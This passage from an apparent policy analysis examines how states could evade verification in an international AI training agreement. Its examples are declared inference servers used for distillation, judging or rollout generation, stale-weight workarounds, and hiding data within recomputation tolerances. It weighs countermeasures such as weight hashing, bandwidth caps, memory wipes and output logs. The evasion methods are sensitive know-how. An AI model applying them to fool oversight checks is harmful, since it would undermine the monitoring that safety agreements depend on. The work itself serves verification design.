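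Iran's case raises the harder problem of a state that refuses to let inspectors investigate at all. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal a violation in itself, or presume that the state is hiding something, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Either rule might still take months to have any effect. The IAEA's board didn't refer Iran to the Security Council until more than a year after inspectors lost access to the uranium.

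An AI agreement would need a faster response, such as requiring the operator to switch off any chips that inspectors have been unable to monitor for more than a few hours. The verifier would also need a way to confirm from outside the building that the power was off, because a state that had expelled its inspectors might not obey the rule.

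## Unchanged inference servers that feed training elsewhere

Servers declared for inference could help to train a model in another building even if their seals are intact, every hash matches, and every chip that inspectors can't monitor is powered off. This is possible because much of modern training consists of running a model and collecting its outputs. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the growing use of computing to run models will affect governance very differently depending on whether it serves outside users or a training programme inside the lab. Inspectors can't distinguish these two uses from a weight hash, which is the same in both cases.

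Requiring weights to stay constant does not prevent an approved model from writing text that could be used to train a different model, because the approved weights and their hashes never change. The requirement does make it much harder to use the server to generate rollouts, the scored attempts used in reinforcement learning, for a model being trained elsewhere. That model changes with every training step, so the server would normally have to keep loading new weights, none of which would be on the allowlist.

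### An approved model as a teacher

In distillation, a developer collects one model's answers to a large set of questions and trains another model to give similar answers. Ansari lists it among the methods that can get around limits on training compute and that regulators can't yet check for.

A developer can have the approved model attempt each problem many times, keep only the attempts that pass a test, such as running the code, and train a new model on them. The kept answers are better than the approved model's average answer, so the new model may improve on the approved model. Without this selection, a model that only copies the approved model is unlikely to become much better than it.

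An approved model can also contribute to training elsewhere without writing any of the training text. Reinforcement learning needs something to score each rollout. When no program can check the answers, developers often use another model as the judge, according to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 80 methods. An approved model could judge rollouts for an entire training run with its own weights unchanged.

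A cheater would be limited mainly by the hidden hardware available for training, and rarely by the supply of text. Training an adapter for Llama 3.1 70B would cross the draft treaty's threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP at about 36 billion tokens. At 2,000 tokens a second per GPU, the speed Cankaya and colleagues assumed in their storage estimate, the example server could generate that many in 26 days, and a thousand such servers could do it in under 40 minutes.

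The allowlist still limits the cheater's use of the new model, because the model could not run on any declared server. This would matter a lot to a company that wanted to sell the model, but less to a state that wanted it for secret work or planned to leave the agreement and load it onto all its servers at once.

### How much of reinforcement learning is generation

Rollouts are a larger contribution to training. They are slow to generate because the model produces one token at a time, and in the simplest arrangement each weight update has to wait for the longest rollout in the batch to finish.

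Suppose a cheater has a small hidden data centre and many declared servers. If the declared servers could generate all the rollouts, the hidden one would only have to do the updates. A constancy rule that stopped this would force the cheater to do both jobs on the hidden hardware. If generation takes up a fraction $r$ of the total time, the run would slow down by a factor of up to

$$\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

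Measurements of $r$ vary widely. *ReFlow* (2026) gives a typical figure, and *History Rhymes* (2025) reports measurements for models trained on mathematics and code. The slowdowns below follow from the formula.

| Training run | Share of time spent on generation | Slowdown for the cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Production-style answers (Gholipour and colleagues) | 49% | 2 times |
| The same with long reasoning (Gholipour and colleagues) | 58% | 2.4 times |
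| Typical figure (*ReFlow*) | About 80% | 5 times |
| Code, answers of up to 16,000 tokens (*History Rhymes*) | 84% | 6 times |
| Mathematics, answers of up to 16,000 tokens (*History Rhymes*) | 91% | 11 times |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens or more (*History Rhymes*) | Over 95% | Over 20 times |

These are shares of time, which is not quite the same as computation. GPUs sit idle for some of that time until the longest rollout finishes, and a cheater could organise the work better, so the larger slowdown estimates are probably too high. However, models increasingly learn from long chains of reasoning and tasks with many steps, both of which increase the share.

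A constancy rule would therefore make this kind of cheating perhaps two to twenty times slower, assuming the cheater can't add more hidden hardware. But a run that would have taken a week with the declared servers' help might still finish within a few months without it.

### Why rollouts need fresh weights

The slowdown applies only if the check would catch the declared servers generating rollouts. In ordinary reinforcement learning it probably would, because the servers that generate rollouts load new weights every few minutes.

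At Shavit's suggested rate of one random snapshot per chip every ten days, a server with eight GPUs would average 5.6 snapshots a week. If it spent the whole week generating rollouts with unregistered weights, the chance of it taking no snapshots would be about 0.4%. A determined operator would try to load newer weights where the hash doesn't cover them, so the check has to cover adapters and the rest of the memory too.

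The cheater could instead refresh the weights rarely, or never, and accept rollouts from an out-of-date model. Researchers call this staleness and usually measure it as the number of updates by which the generating model lags behind the model in training. They study it because running generation and training at the same time saves money but leaves some rollouts slightly out of date.

Generating training data with slightly outdated weights does no obvious harm. *DORA* (2026) describes a system that keeps several versions of a model generating at once. Its developers used it to train a model with roughly 500 billion weights on thousands of accelerators, and in tests on public benchmarks, training converged as well as it did with fresh weights. *Part II* (2025) presents a system called ROLL Flash and reports that training and generation can overlap without hurting the model's performance, though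 ROLL Flash limits how far the generating model may fall behind the one being trained.

In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics and varied only the maximum lag. Over a 400-step test, larger lags slowed early learning, and the delay was greatest with a maximum lag of eight updates.

*GAC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports more dramatic results with a smaller model of 1.7 billion weights. Training with fresh weights was stable. With a lag of eight updates, the model improved until around step 220, when its scores collapsed and did not recover. With lags of 16 and 32, it collapsed at around steps 150 and 130.

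Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, looked for a general rule, using a common form of reinforcement learning without any correction for staleness. They refreshed the generating model every $S$ updates and tried different step sizes $\eta$. The largest step size that kept training stable was roughly

$$\eta_{\max} \propto \frac{1}{S}.$$

If a cheater refreshes the inference servers' weights a tenth as often, each update can be only about a tenth as large. One interpretation is that a model can move only a certain distance from the version that generated its rollouts before training breaks down. Each refresh lets it move that far again. Under a constancy rule there would be no refreshes, so the model might have to stay within that distance for the whole run.

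This result is promising for verification, but it comes mainly from models with 1 to 3 billion weights, and better methods can tolerate more staleness. Xu and colleagues noticed that successive updates pointed in nearly the same direction before each collapse. When they reduced this tendency, training stayed stable and nearly matched results with fresh weights, even at long lags. However, the longest lag in their main comparison was 32 updates, while a cheater who obeyed the constancy rule would face a lag that kept growing until the end of the run.

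The cheater is then back to using the approved model as a teacher. The new model can learn from the approved model's attempts but can't generate its own on the declared servers, so training loses much of what makes reinforcement learning effective.

### Sending weights over a slow link

The verifier could also slow the refreshes by limiting how much data can enter a rack of servers. Clymer (2026), in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, considers a limit of 100 KB per second. The estimate starts from Google, which in late 2025 had computing power equal to about 3 million H100s and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. If each rack has the power of 100 H100s, that is 30,000 racks, and each would process

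$$\frac{480\times10^{12}}{30{,}000 \times 2.59\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}} \approx 6{,}200$$

tokens a second. The post gives 12 billion a second, which is a slip, but its next figure, 20 KB of input per second, fits the corrected number at about three bytes per token. The proposed limit therefore still stands.

The limit may be too tight for a busy rack, though, because Google's average includes quiet periods and chips doing other work. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate that 72 GPUs serving a large model at full speed need about 1.4 MB per second. They tested a limit of 1 MB per second on two machines with two A100 GPUs each. Standard training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the machines, while serving text needed about 10 KB per second. Image generation came closest to the limit, peaking at about 700 KB per second.

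Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that such a limit may not stop reinforcement learning, since so much of it is inference. What the limit can do is delay the new weights. Clymer uses the example of a 100 GB model split into 32 parts that can work independently, each about 3 GB. At 100 KB per second, sending one part takes

$$\frac{3\times10^9}{10^5} = 30{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or 8 hours and 20 minutes. The table also shows the whole 700 GB example model, and an update that sends only the weights that changed. In one system that Gholipour and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 2% of the weights changed at each step, which for the example model would be up to 14 GB.

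| Data sent to one rack | At 100 KB per second | At 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| One 3 GB part | 8.3 hours | 50 minutes |
| 2% of the example model | 39 hours | 3.9 hours |
| The whole example model | 81 days | 8 days |

Clymer thinks a delay of a few hours probably wouldn't hinder the cheater, because rollouts are taking longer anyway and training can tolerate late updates. But the staleness experiments suggest the cheater would have to choose between harmful staleness and a much slower run. If the trainer kept updating every five minutes, it would make 100 updates while a 3 GB part was in transit, far beyond the lags that caused trouble. If it made only four updates between refreshes, a run of 1,000 updates would take 87 days instead of three and a half.

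An honest operator also has to load models, and 81 days is too long to wait. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending approved weights through a server that the verifier trusts. The server would check the weights before letting them bypass the limit.

### Three thresholds for slowing training

Clymer asks what verification would have to achieve to slow training substantially, assuming that a country might hide about 5% of its computing power in secret data centres. For comparison, the post says that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military equipment had a median error of about 15%. With the hidden 5% doing the updates and the declared 95% generating rollouts, training could continue at close to its normal efficiency. To be confident of preventing this, Clymer would want at least one of the following:

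- The verifier accounts for more than 95% of the declared servers' computation or memory.
- The operator wipes the servers' memory every few minutes.
- Recomputing outputs limits hidden messages to less than 0.01% of the traffic.

The 95% figure comes from the size of the hidden data centres. If a cheater can misuse less than 5% of the declared servers, those servers could still almost double the cheater's computing power, but that is far better than multiplying it by twenty.

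Checking the declared weights would not be enough to reach 95%. On the example server, they fill 62% of the HBM, so the verifier would have to account for another 372 GB, most of it working memory that changes constantly. A commenter on the post suggested that just keeping registered weights in each GPU's memory would leave too little room for training. Clymer agreed that this was a valid measure but was looking for ones that didn't require trust in existing hardware. Keeping the weights in memory would also do less to prevent rollouts, because generating them doesn't require room for gradients or optimizer state.

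Another problem with accounting for 95% of the computation is that honest operators' servers are often idle. Shi and colleagues studied low-traffic services that together held about 4,000 GPUs. About 3,000 of those GPUs received no real requests in either of the two weeks examined, because the company was keeping them ready for tests or to restore older versions. A verifier who insisted on 95% would have to make the operator switch such chips off or fill their idle time with work the verifier could check.

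Wiping memory every few minutes looks impractical. Amodo Design estimates that a single wipe of a modern server takes 43 minutes even without drives, and Clymer's table lists wipes as "maybe impractical". But the interval can be longer if the data limit holds. At 100 KB per second, a 3 GB part takes more than eight hours to arrive, so a wipe every eight hours would erase it before it was complete. With 47 minutes offline each time, including reloading, this would take up about 10% of the server's time. At 1 MB per second, the same part arrives in 50 minutes, and the server would spend nearly all its time being wiped and reloaded. Clymer's shorter interval leaves a margin for models divided into much smaller parts, although Clymer knows of no model near the frontier that works well in pieces of about 5 MB.

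The leakage threshold applies because rollouts from an undeclared model would fail recomputation unless the cheater hid them among the small differences that the test tolerates. Clymer puts this allowance at 1% of outputs for the prototypes of the time. Cankaya and colleagues' estimate of 0.1 bits per token is similar, because a token chosen from 200,000 possibilities can carry at most 17.6 bits, and 0.1 bits is about 0.6% of that. Both figures are far above the 0.01% threshold.

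The 0.01% threshold may be stricter than necessary. Clymer cites an experiment in which performance began to fall when the trainer used only one rollout in 16, or about 6%, and a 1% limit would already be past that point. Clymer still expects that a cheater who picks the most informative rollouts could manage with 1%, and chose 0.01% because it is far below anything in published work. Nobody seems to have measured what happens in between. Exact reruns would avoid the question if they worked on large models.

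Clymer wrote the post after about a week's research. At the time, he knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds, and he called it an open question whether this kind of verification could be ready quickly. After further thought and conversations, he added a note saying he believed that developers could build such measures at short notice, would prototype some of them within months, and would probably succeed with proof of memory and recomputed outputs.

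Even then, he expected the measures to work against current training methods, not all possible ones. He guessed that developers would need at least a year to find methods that got around them, unless AI systems were doing much of the research.

### Recording and limiting outputs

None of the three thresholds would stop the approved model from acting as a teacher. The declared model would account for all the computation, a wipe would remove nothing that mattered, and every recomputed answer would match. To prevent this, an agreement would need rules about the model's outputs.

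Operators could record where the servers' outputs go by verifying the identity of large customers and logging how much text each receives. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to count the chip-hours each customer uses and issue warnings as the total approaches a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. Operators could count tokens in the same way.

A log shows only the first recipient of a text, who can pass it on to anyone. Ansari also points out that a customer turned away by one provider can divide its work among several. Providers could make this harder by sharing their counts, but that would give a regulator a detailed picture of who uses AI. A domestic regulator could keep the names to itself and show the rival state only the totals. If inspectors later found a suspicious set of training data, they might be able to use the stored traffic to check whether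 the data contained answers from a declared server.

Rollouts also look different from most ordinary use. Gholipour and colleagues describe large batches of tasks that recur repeatedly, with several attempts at each. The trainer also needs the probability that the model gave to each token, which few users see. The approved serving program could withhold these probabilities and flag heavily repeated prompts. This would inconvenience researchers who query models in much the same way to test them, and it wouldn't prevent training on the text alone. A flag would be a reason to question the customer but wouldn't prove a violation.

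Another approach is to restrict which models operators may serve. Weaker models are less useful for training others, and if the approved models already have public weights, a cheater could run them in secret anyway, so the declared servers would provide only extra capacity. But the strongest models are likely to be the most useful to honest customers, and withdrawing them would remove much of the reason for allowing inference at all. The states would also argue about which models to allow, since the one with the better models would lose more. A compromise might keep the strongest models available to people through a chat service, while allowing bulk automated use only of weaker ones.

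A cap on total volume would be easier to check, because a network tap can measure volume without inspecting the content, but no sensible total would separate teaching from ordinary service. By Clymer's figures, Google processes 36 billion tokens in a little over three minutes. A cap for each customer makes more sense. At a billion tokens a month, one customer would need three years to collect 36 billion. Large businesses with a legitimate need for more could apply for an exemption and accept an inspection. The cap would do little against an operator that invented customers, so it would depend on the same identity checks as the log.

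Inspectors could also look for the training instead of trying to control the text that servers produce. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors broad access to leading AI companies in each other's countries. They would work beside employees and have read-only access to messages, code and records of computing jobs. They could see what a training dataset was meant to teach, measure how much a model improved after further training, and monitor how much computing went to running models internally. This evidence would help them judge whether an approved model is teaching another one.

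Companies would object to revealing their trade secrets. The essay's answer is that states can already steal most of them by hacking or recruiting employees, so inspection would change less than it seems to. This may well be true of current security, but a company could still reasonably prefer the risk of theft to handing everything over.

The essay proposes finding hidden projects by counting chips from manufacturers' production and sales records, with satellite images and electricity use as a further check. If those counts missed 5% of a country's chips, inspectors would never see the buildings where Clymer expects the training to happen. Inspectors would help most against a company acting without its government's knowledge, and least against a government that had built a secret data centre and could order a company to supply it with text.
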